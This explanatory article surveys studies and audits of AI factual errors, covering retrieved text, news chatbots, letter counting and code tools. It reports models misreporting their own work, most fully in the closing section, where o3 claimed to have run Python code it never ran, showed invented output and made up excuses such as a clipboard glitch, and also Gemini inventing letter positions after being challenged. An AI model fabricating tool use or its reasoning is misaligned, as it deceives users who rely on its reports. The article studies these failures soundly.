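The researchers first checked by hand whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer each of 115 difficult questions. It was sufficient for 63 and insufficient for 52. They then recorded how five models from 2024 answered the questions.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 37% | 54% |
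| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 19% | 73% |
| Gemma 27B | 25% | 35% | 56% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely gave a wrong answer when the text was sufficient, but it answered more than a third of the questions wrongly when the text was insufficient. GPT-4o's error rate hardly differed between the two groups. With so few questions, each one moves a rate by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

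For a larger test, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro do the labelling, after finding that it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. They used about 1,450 questions from three public sets, excluding those with false premises. In one set, 55% of the questions came with insufficient text. Retrieval improved accuracy overall but made models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%.

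Some of that change is welcome, since a model should decline less often when it has been given the answer. It is more worrying that Gemma answered 10% of questions wrongly without any text and 66% wrongly when the text was insufficient. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the 10% covers all the questions and the 66% only those where retrieval had failed, which may have been harder. But the increase is large, and the researchers suggest that having any text makes a model more confident.

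Making the model decline whenever the text is insufficient would prevent some errors but also discard many right answers, because leading models still got 35% to 62% of these questions right. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, filled in a missing step from what they had learned, or guessed correctly between yes and no. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small program to predict errors from whether the text was labeled sufficient and the model's stated confidence. Using its predictions to choose which questions to decline raised accuracy on the rest by up to about 10%.

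Training a model to decline worked less well. The researchers trained a small Mistral model on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". After training, it declined only 1% or 2% of the time on one set of questions, down from 12%, and its error rate rose from 59% to about 75%. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a system Google has since developed that keeps searching until it has enough text to answer. That should help when the answer is spread over several documents, but it can't find an origin for a saying that someone made up.

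### When the document contradicts what the model has learned

A model that reads a false page may already have the right answer stored in its weights. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often it abandons that answer. They collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and people's birthplaces, each with a document that gave the answer, and then changed the answer in the document. For example, they multiplied numbers by anything from 0.1 to 10, and replaced names with variants that ranged from believable to silly, such as "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface" for "Bob Green".

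Each model answered first from memory and then with a document. The table covers cases where the model's first answer was right and the document was wrong.

| Model (2024) | Kept the right answer | Switched to the document's answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 7% |
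| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 14% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 26% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives switching rates exactly half as large, apparently because it divides by a different number of cases.)

The models resisted some errors better than others. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee, it answered 1975 from memory. It corrected this to 1976 when given a document with the right year. When altered documents gave other years, it accepted 1965 but rejected 1899 and 2053 and went back to 1975. In general, the further a document was from the model's own answer, the less often the model followed it. Models also followed documents less often when they had given their first answer a high probability.

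The prompt told the models to use the retrieved text to answer the question, so some of the switching came from following that instruction. A GPT-4 model followed documents less often when the prompt told it to use its own judgement. Adding four more documents on related subjects also cut GPT-4o's switching rate from 58% to 38%.

A model that trusts documents still does better on most questions. GPT-4o got 47% of the questions right from memory and 94% with a correct document. Suppose that a share e of documents is wrong, and that GPT-4o then gets a question right only if it knew the answer and keeps it. Its accuracy is

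0.94 × (1 − e) + 0.47 × 0.33 × e.

This falls below 47% only when e is above about 0.6. For questions like these, a search would have to return wrong documents more than half the time before GPT-4o would answer better without them. The question about rocks is the reverse case, because any current model would probably answer it correctly from memory, and the best-matching page was a joke.

Wu and colleagues also tried a correction that uses this trade-off. It compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, each relative to its usual confidence in that situation, and keeps the answer with the higher relative confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy on a mixture of right and wrong documents rose from 62% to 75%, but the model more often kept its own wrong answer when the document was right.

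These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included far more false documents than a normal search would return. But the weakness remains. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) found that AI research agents often accepted a fabricated dataset over an existing one.

### Who asks how many rocks to eat?

Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that the famous wrong answers were in one sense correct. Someone who repeats the rocks question after reading about the answer already knows not to eat rocks. That person wants the absurd reply to laugh at and share, and would be disappointed by a sensible one. The joke also depends on imagining a user who might take the advice seriously. Sarkar therefore advises researchers not to present such answers alongside genuine failures or use them as a reason to redesign AI systems.

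The argument fits what Google reported about searches for rocks, and it explains why the number of screenshots is a poor measure of how often ordinary users get bad answers. It is weaker for questions that someone might ask sincerely, such as how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza. Sarkar accepts that a less obvious error can mislead people who lack the background to recognise it, and leaves those cases for later work. The "Perspectives" update is one such case. Ray was asking for real news, and she writes that a client had sent her false information about search from an AI-written blog.

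Questions that weren't chosen for being funny give a better estimate of ordinary performance. Landymore reports in *Analysis Finds That Google’s AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation* that the startup Oumi put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google for The New York Times. AI Overviews got 85% right in the first round, in October, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved them to a newer model. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro got 28% of the same questions wrong in tests by Kalai and colleagues, so search probably still removes many more errors than it adds.

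Google objected that the questions don't reflect what people search for, and SimpleQA's questions are harder than most everyday ones. The analysis also estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour by applying the 9% error rate to about five trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. A WashU (2026) audit of searches on trending topics found AI Overviews on only 13.7% of them, although the share was nearly 65% for searches phrased as questions. At 13.7%, the same calculation gives about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

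## Audits of chatbots that search the news

Journalists and fact-checkers who test chatbots on the news report far higher failure rates than those measured with SimpleQA, even though the chatbots can search the web. In one audit, chatbots failed more than 60% of the time. Much of the gap exists because the auditors asked different kinds of questions from SimpleQA's and counted different things as failures. News is also harder to search for than an artist's birthday, because the right answer may be only a few hours old and a false version may have reached the web first.

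### Finding the article behind an excerpt

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results.

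A fully correct reply had to identify the right article, publisher and web address. Together the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and xAI's Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. More than half of the replies from Grok 3 and Gemini cited invented or broken addresses.

ChatGPT got 134 of its 200 queries wrong. It was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). It never declined to answer, and it expressed doubt in only 15 replies. Even if all 15 were wrong, about nine in ten of its wrong answers expressed no doubt. Of the eight tools, only Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more queries right than their free equivalents but also more wrong, mainly because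 they answered queries that the free ones declined.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot gets the news itself wrong, because few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. Some of the publishers also block the programs that AI companies use to fetch pages, so a tool may have had no way to find the article. In such cases, the researchers expected the tool to decline or express doubt rather than answer correctly. They ran each query once and warn that a repeat would give different replies.

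Only OpenAI and Microsoft responded to the researchers, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with partners to improve citations. The Next Web wrote in May 2026 that the numbers had not improved, but its evidence came from a different study.

### Answers graded by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions from their audiences, in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 replies as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the reply separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a point of view that its source did not contain.

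They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the replies, and at least some issue in 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's problems with sources raise the overall rate considerably. Without Gemini, it would be about 34%. The four assistants were similar on accuracy alone, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of replies. A reply with every fact right could still fail because it gave no source or cited a page that did not support it.

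The prompts may have made sourcing worse, because each included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely add. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France programme as if it were reporting. The instruction may have made Gemini more likely to use that programme, but Gemini should still have recognised it as satire. The broadcasters also have an interest in the results, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

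The EBU was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the figure described assistants more than a year old.

### "Who is the Pope?"

In the last days of May 2025, one of the 30 questions the broadcasters asked the assistants was who the Pope was. Pope Francis had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him, so a reply could fail by naming Francis.

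When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked in Swedish, ChatGPT answered that Francis was the current leader of the Catholic Church. It added, correctly, that he was the first pope from Latin America and the first Jesuit pope. One of its two citations led to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which is unrelated to the question. The journalists faulted the reply for its outdated information and its sourcing.

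Gemini, asked in Dutch, also named Francis as the current pope. It gave no links and suggested looking for articles on the Dutch broadcaster's website. Copilot, also asked in Dutch, wrote that the current pope was Francis and then that he had died on 21 April 2025. It cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis for both statements.

Copilot seems to have contradicted itself because it added the date of Francis's death without revising the older claim that he was the current pope. The date was probably too recent to be in the model's training text, so it presumably came from the retrieved page, while years of training text described Francis as the current pope. Wu and colleagues found models giving up a correct answer when a document contradicted it, but here Copilot kept an outdated answer despite a correct document. The EBU did not test this explanation.

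Gemini also made the opposite of the cow-egg mistake: it rejected a true premise. When Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered that the astronauts had not been stuck and that the user might be thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. An assistant needs current facts to reject false premises without also rejecting true ones.

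### Fewer refusals and more false answers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tests chatbots only on false claims, choosing ten that are spreading online for each round. It puts each claim to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots' results from August 2024 and August 2025. The last row below is 100% minus the other two rows.

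| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The headline covers only the first row. Corrections also became more common, so whether the chatbots improved depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with a refusal. NewsGuard (2025) also publishes a broader "fail rate" that counts false answers and refusals equally, which fell from 49% to 35%.

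Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a correction earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a false answer incurs a penalty. With a penalty of 1 point, the chatbots' score per 100 prompts falls from 33 to 30. With a penalty of 3, it falls from −3 to −40. The 2025 chatbots score higher than the earlier ones only if the penalty is below about 0.8 points. Many people would probably set it higher for propaganda about a war.

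Audits can encourage guessing when they penalise refusals. NewsGuard's fail rate counts refusals as well as falsehoods, and the EBU lists refusing a legitimate news question as an error. The EBU also criticises assistants for overconfidence, and notes that they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

### Whether web search caused the rise

NewsGuard argues that web search led chatbots to stop declining prompts and start repeating misinformation they find online. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that at about the same time as developers gave chatbots access to the web, they also updated them to decline fewer prompts.

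The second change could account for the whole rise. Of every 100 prompts in August 2024, the chatbots answered 69 and got 18 of those wrong, or 26%. If they had kept those answers and also answered the 31 prompts they declined, they would have had to get 17 of the 31 wrong, or 55%, to reach 35% overall. That is plausible because chatbots probably decline the harder questions.

Results for individual chatbots don't fit either explanation neatly. Perplexity was a search service from the start, and in August 2024 it corrected every false claim rather than refusing to answer. A year later it repeated 47% of false claims, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Claude stayed at 10% and Mistral's chatbot at 37%, although both gained web search in between. After an earlier test by the newspaper Les Echos, Mistral had attributed its problems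 to differences between assistants with and without web search, Euronews (2025) reports.

The fail rate may depend as much on the choice of claims as on anything the developers did. In June 2025 it was 40%. In July it was 25%, with 20% false answers and 5% refusals, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). In August it rose to 35%. If NewsGuard had compared July 2025 with August 2024, it would have found that false answers rose only from 18% to 20%.

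A round with ten claims is a small sample even if it produces 300 replies, because chatbots tend to fail on the same claims. In August 2025, for example, six of the ten chatbots repeated a story from a Russian influence operation that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. NewsGuard attributed June's poor result to false claims that had spread before there was accurate reporting for chatbots to find. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, with 11 chatbots and ten new claims.

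In the BBC's part of the EBU study, chatbots refused less often without giving worse answers. Compared with a similar BBC test six months earlier, refusals fell from 13 to 1, and the share of replies with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Most of the questions were not built on false claims, so search had less chance to do harm.

Search probably contributes to the false answers, since some chatbots cited propaganda sites. But a chatbot without search can also accept a false claim from a leading question, as ChatGPT did with cow eggs. Separating the causes would require testing the same model on the same claims with search on and off. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* made that kind of comparison for false statements in general, and search helped overall.

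### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested search engines as well as chatbots, because testing chatbots alone can't show whether people would do better without them. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the testers turned each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran into a neutral question and a leading one, then put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

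A chatbot's reply counted as a successful correction only if it opened by challenging the claim, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

When comparing chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. For a search engine, that meant every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. Even so, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links below them, though Google's summaries, unlike Bing's, corrected most of the false stories.

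The 75% is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's earlier results, because NPR used no prompts from people trying to spread a claim. Google objected to the method, arguing that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links, and that queries like NPR's are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar objection. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Bing no longer generates a summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with it.

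Google's first point has some merit. Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, but added that it could find no official confirmation. The warning came in the sixth paragraph, where many readers would miss it.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors in five months of asking chatbots about false claims and fake images, including one of a Ryanair cabin. Some chatbots were wrong even after Full Fact had published a correction. The count doesn't show how often chatbots make errors, and fact-checkers ask about material chosen because it misleads people. An earlier Full Fact check, reported by The Independent, shows why such material is hard for search. Google Lens linked a video of a confrontation on a train to a real stabbing near Huntingdon, but the video was almost certainly AI-generated. A search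 could find many accurate reports about the stabbing, but none would reveal that the video was fake.

### Whether citations support the claims

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the Washington University audit of trending searches, compared Google's summaries with the pages they cite. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers collected 7,583 Overviews. They used a language model to split these into 98,020 single claims and check each claim against all the pages its Overview cited. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

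The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of Overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

An unsupported claim may still be true. One Overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. Xu and colleagues did not read the social media and video pages that many Overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The audit also wrongly flagged some weather forecasts because the pages had changed by the time the researchers fetched them. Google responded, according to NPR, that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and run related searches in the background.

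The claims that contradict their sources are harder to excuse. For example, an Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its sources explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu and colleagues) found that the cited pages supported 95% of health claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical Overviews, found support for only 47% of 12,175 statements that had a citation. Much of the difference probably comes from method. The first study accepted support from any page the Overview cited, while the medical study checked each statement against its own citation. The medical study also used a different checking program and different questions. The medical Overviews still earned 84% of the available points on criteria that physicians had agreed on, so much of the advice was apparently sound even where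 the cited page did not support it.

### Why SimpleQA scores look so much better

GPT-5-thinking with web search got 95% of SimpleQA questions right. The audits asked different questions and scored the replies differently.

| Test | What the chatbots had to do | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight search tools, February 2025 | Find the source of an excerpt | Wrong details, such as the article or address | Over 60% |
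| Four assistants, May–June 2025 | Answer audience questions about the news | A significant issue on any of five criteria | 45% |
| Ten chatbots, August 2025 | Respond to ten false claims | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Six chatbots, July 2026 | Respond to 15 false stories | Anything less than a full correction | About 25% |
| AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Summarise results for trending searches | A claim that the cited pages don't support | 11% of claims |

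Much of the gap between these results comes from how replies were scored. AI Overviews answered 91% of SimpleQA questions correctly in February 2026. A few weeks later, their sources supported 89% of their claims, but only 42% of the Overviews had support for every claim. The EBU's journalists also graded whole replies, and a long reply has more chances to contain an error than a single date does. They found significant problems of some kind in 45% of replies and significant problems with accuracy in 20%.

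Changing facts also affect the results. SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers could change, such as "Who is the Pope?" Not counting sourcing problems, the EBU's journalists found significant issues in 47% of replies about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

NewsGuard's questions also start from a false claim, and the people who spread that claim may have written most of the pages that match it. SimpleQA questions have true premises, and at least one page gives the answer to each.

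The use of free versions is a weaker explanation for the errors. The free ChatGPT in the EBU study ran on GPT-4o, and a search version of GPT-4o got 90% on SimpleQA. The BBC's first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and found more problems than the second, which used free ones. In the Tow Center's test, the paid tools made more errors than the free ones. Paid versions didn't reliably make fewer errors in 2025, though newer models may have improved since.

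### Whether readers notice

A wrong reply does less damage if the reader checks it. In the Reuters Institute's survey for 2026, 4% of people said they "always" or "often" click from a chatbot's answer to its sources, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, but only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week. If all the frequent clickers were among those weekly users, they would make up about 40% of them.

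In the same survey, 44% of people who used chatbots for news trusted AI-generated news, compared with 17% of those who didn't. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to use them, so this doesn't show that use creates trust. A BBC survey found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. In research the EBU cites, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true.

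These surveys record what people say about themselves, so they don't show whether people would spot a particular error. Someone who read only the Overview about Artemis II would have no reason to suspect that a cited page contradicted it. Opening the cited page would reveal that mistake, but clicking would not have helped with most of Grok 3's answers in the Tow Center's test, where 154 citations led to error pages.

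Mike Caulfield, a specialist in checking online information, told NPR that he asks chatbots to recheck the evidence and sources after their first answer, and that the second answer is usually better. With search on, the second attempt can find new pages, but it can still rely on an unreliable one. For anything important, a reader still needs to open the source and find the sentence that supports the claim.

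## Letter counts, sums and code that was never run

Web search is little help when nobody has published the answer. No page gives the product of two random six-digit numbers, or the number of r's in a word that someone has just misspelled. A short program can compute either exactly, and current models write such programs easily. But a model first has to detect that a question needs one, and some models have described running code that never ran.

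### Letters inside tokens

GPT-4o's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, divides "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). The model receives three numbers, one for each token, instead of ten letters. To count the r's, it must have learned that the tokens contain zero, one and two r's respectively, and it must add those numbers. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) notes that not knowing the spelling of one token is enough to make the total wrong, even if the model counts perfectly.

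In August 2024, people shared conversations in which ChatGPT counted only two r's in "strawberry". Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) quotes one in which the user spelled out the word and counted three. ChatGPT replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" to make it seem to have three. In another exchange, a chatbot wrote that the r in "straw" is part of the word but doesn't change the count.

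Models have justified other wrong counts in equally odd ways. The examples below come from the programmers' forum Hacker News, the blogger minimaxir (2025) and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026).

| Question | Model's count | Right count | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| e's in "egregious" (Gemini) | 3 | 2 | One e is between the two g's, one follows the r, and one is between the i and the o |
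| b's in "blueberry" (GPT-5 Chat) | 3 | 2 | It spelled the word "blueberrby" |
| r's in "cranberry" (GPT-5.5) | 2 | 3 | When questioned, it blamed a "counting error" |

Gemini first counted the e's correctly. When the user asked if it was sure, it changed its answer and gave made-up letter positions that matched the new count.

### Whether tokens are the cause

Tokens explain why counting letters is harder for a model than for a child, but they don't explain all the errors. On the day GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2025) posted a conversation in which it kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's, despite repeated objections. minimaxir notes that Healy had typed the word in several ways, some of which split it into single letters, and that GPT-5 still counted three. One of Healy's students asked the same question and got the right answer.

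minimaxir then put the question to ten models, 274 times each. Most were right every time, so the task isn't beyond language models in general. GPT-5 Chat was often wrong, although it had no trouble with "strawberry", which developers had probably added to their training data by then. Many of its correct replies began with "three" and changed to "two" after the model had spelled out the word.

*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) found that forcing models to read a word one letter at a time did not help them count. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models and found almost no relationship between the number of tokens in a word and whether a model counted a letter correctly (an average correlation of −0.05). Accuracy was more strongly correlated with the length of the word (−0.21) and the size of the correct count (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when models had to locate a letter, and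 models tended to do worse at this when the letter was inside a long token. They counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but located its last occurrence only 32% of the time.

A model may even contain the right count internally when it gives a wrong answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read letter counts from the internal numbers of small open models. The early and middle layers contained the information, but a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word.

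Developers have fixed the famous examples faster than the general problem. In April 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that it could count the r's in "strawberry", and users replied with "cranberry" as a counterexample. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overview was still saying in June that "Google" contains P's.

### Football teams that don't end in "s"

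About two months after GPT-5's release, users asked ChatGPT whether any American football team in the NFL has a name that doesn't end in "s". All 32 names end in "s". Landymore's *ChatGPT Has a Stroke When You Ask It This Specific Question* describes a reply that began by listing two such teams, the Miami Dolphins and the Green Bay Packers, and then noted that both end in "s". The reply promised to be careful and named the Washington Commanders and the Chicago Bears, with the same result. Several paragraphs later, it promised the correct answer "for real this time" and listed three more teams that end in "s".

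ChatGPT correctly identified the last letter of each name, so hidden letters can't explain this reply. It went wrong by opening with "yes". A correct answer requires checking all 32 names, and ChatGPT answered before checking any, as GPT-4 did with prime numbers. Unlike GPT-4, it kept correcting its wrong examples, but each time it then tried again to find two teams. In other users' conversations it eventually reached the right answer. Landymore suspects that GPT-5's router sent the question to a lighter model instead of one that reasons first.

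### How running code gives the right count

A model with a code tool can count the r's with two lines of Python, a common programming language:

```
word = "strawberry"
print(word.count("r"))
```

1. The model writes these lines as ordinary tokens, in a format that marks them as a request to run code.
2. The software around the model stops generating text and passes the lines to an interpreter, a program that carries out code.
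3. The interpreter stores the word as ten separate characters, compares each with "r" and prints 3.
4. The software adds the 3 to the model's input, and the model continues from there, usually by writing that there are three r's.

The model only has to copy the tokens for "strawberry" into its code. The software turns them back into letters before the interpreter reads them, so the model doesn't need to have learned the spelling.

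The football question takes one more line of code, which selects the team names that don't end in "s" and returns an empty list. Here the model has to write out the 32 teams from memory, and the code runs without an error even if one is missing. A program can also run without an error but compute something other than what was asked. Python treats capital and small letters as different, so counting "s" in "Sunday" gives 0.

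Code is especially useful when a question has many possible answers to check. Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong* (2026) describes a puzzle in which A, B, C, D and E are digits, A is not zero, and ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320. The blog's author found seven solutions by hand, then asked ChatGPT for all of them to see if any were missing, but ChatGPT missed some of the seven. A program could try all 90,000 five-digit numbers in well under a second and would find exactly seven solutions.

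### Word problems as programs

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) helped establish this approach in *PAL*. They showed Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few arithmetic problems whose solutions were short programs, then gave it a new problem. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores 23, 5 and 3 under names such as "bagel_cost", multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23. Codex wrote a similar program for the new problem, and a Python interpreter did the arithmetic.

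| Share of problems solved | Answer only | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard (the same with a large number) | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| SVAMP | 69.9% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| MultiArith | 44.0% | 95.9% | 99.2% |

The gain was modest on ordinary problems and large on GSM-Hard, where the researchers had replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. They compared 25 chains of thought for these questions with those for the original versions. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the large numbers mostly affected the calculation.

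Running code doesn't correct faulty reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a bakery makes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a shop. The chain of thought subtracted the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them, and got 62 loaves left instead of 74. Its arithmetic was right, so an interpreter given the same steps would also have returned 62.

In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. They wrote 2,000 arithmetic word problems that varied in how long the numbers were and how many operations were needed. Each model answered once in words and once as a program in Lean, a language better known for checking proofs.

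| Right answers, words → program | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 operations, 3-digit numbers | 99% → 99% | 99% → 100% |
| 2 operations, 6-digit numbers | 95% → 100% | 73% → 100% |
| 6 operations, 3-digit numbers | 97% → 96% | 87% → 95% |
| 6 operations, 6-digit numbers | 76% → 94% | 21% → 92% |
| All problems | 89% → 98% | 71% → 97% |

The researchers had switched off the models' longer internal reasoning, so the difference is probably smaller in ordinary use. Python worked about as well as Lean in a separate test. The smallest model they trained, with 0.6 billion weights, fell from 87% to 44% accuracy as the number of operations rose from two to four. At least 96% of its programs still ran, so most of the lost accuracy came from programs that calculated the wrong thing.

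Code also helps with some counting in pictures. The main model in *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) solved 93% of 392 counting problems on diagrams with code and 63% without it.

### Better answers with weaker reasons

A right answer from a program may come with a worse explanation. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, chosen because code is useful but not enough for a full solution. With the interpreter, average accuracy rose from 38% to 43%, and o4-mini's rose from 45% to 64%.

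They then compared the reasoning behind correct answers. With code, the models left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions (49%, against 46% without it), and GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the solutions written without code in 52% of comparisons. For Claude Opus 4, however, the judge preferred the solutions written with code. In a typical bad case, a model that was asked for a minimum value tried many numbers and reported the smallest result without proving that nothing smaller was possible. That is mostly enough for someone who only wants the number, but it doesn't explain why the number is the minimum.

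### Deciding to use the tool

A calculator helps a model only if the model calls it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well four small models called a calculator when they needed one. Each model first tried each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without help. The researchers counted a model as needing a calculator for any problem it got wrong at least once. They then offered the model a calculator.

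| Model | Problems needing the calculator where the model didn't use it | Other problems where the model used it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 31% |

These percentages are recalculated from the paper's counts, which it reports as shares of all 4,000 problems. Qwen3-8B made the safer kind of mistake, since an unnecessary call mostly wastes time, while a missed one risks a wrong answer.

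The researchers could often predict from a model's internal numbers whether it needed the calculator. In most of the mismatches, the internal signal was right but the model didn't act on it. This resembles the letter counts that small models held internally but didn't give. In both cases, though, the evidence comes from classifiers that the researchers trained, and a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

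Larger models also misjudge when to use tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gave models only tools that were irrelevant to the question. Leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models up to 37.5%. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, when choosing whether to call a tool, did not cleanly separate helpful calls from unhelpful ones.

Instructions are an imprecise way to control when a model uses tools. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompts that discouraged tool use also reduced calls on hard tasks, where the models needed them. When prompts asked for reasoning first, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83% to 48% because the model described its plan to call a tool but never made a valid call. A reader skimming such a reply could easily think the tool had run.

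### The computer that o3 did not have

Shortly before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a version of the model that could not run code. Human testers and AI agents held more than 1,000 conversations with it, and Transluce searched the transcripts for surprising behaviour.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number, and it gave one that was divisible by 3. When the user challenged the number, o3 claimed to have overwhelming statistical evidence that it was prime. Pressed further, o3 claimed to have checked the number with a Python library and displayed the program's supposed output, including its running time.

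o3 still didn't admit that no code had run. It first blamed a typing mistake. Then it wrote that it really had generated a prime but had lost it through a clipboard glitch, and that it could not recover the original because it had already closed the interpreter. Each excuse explained the latest problem and kept the claim that the program existed.

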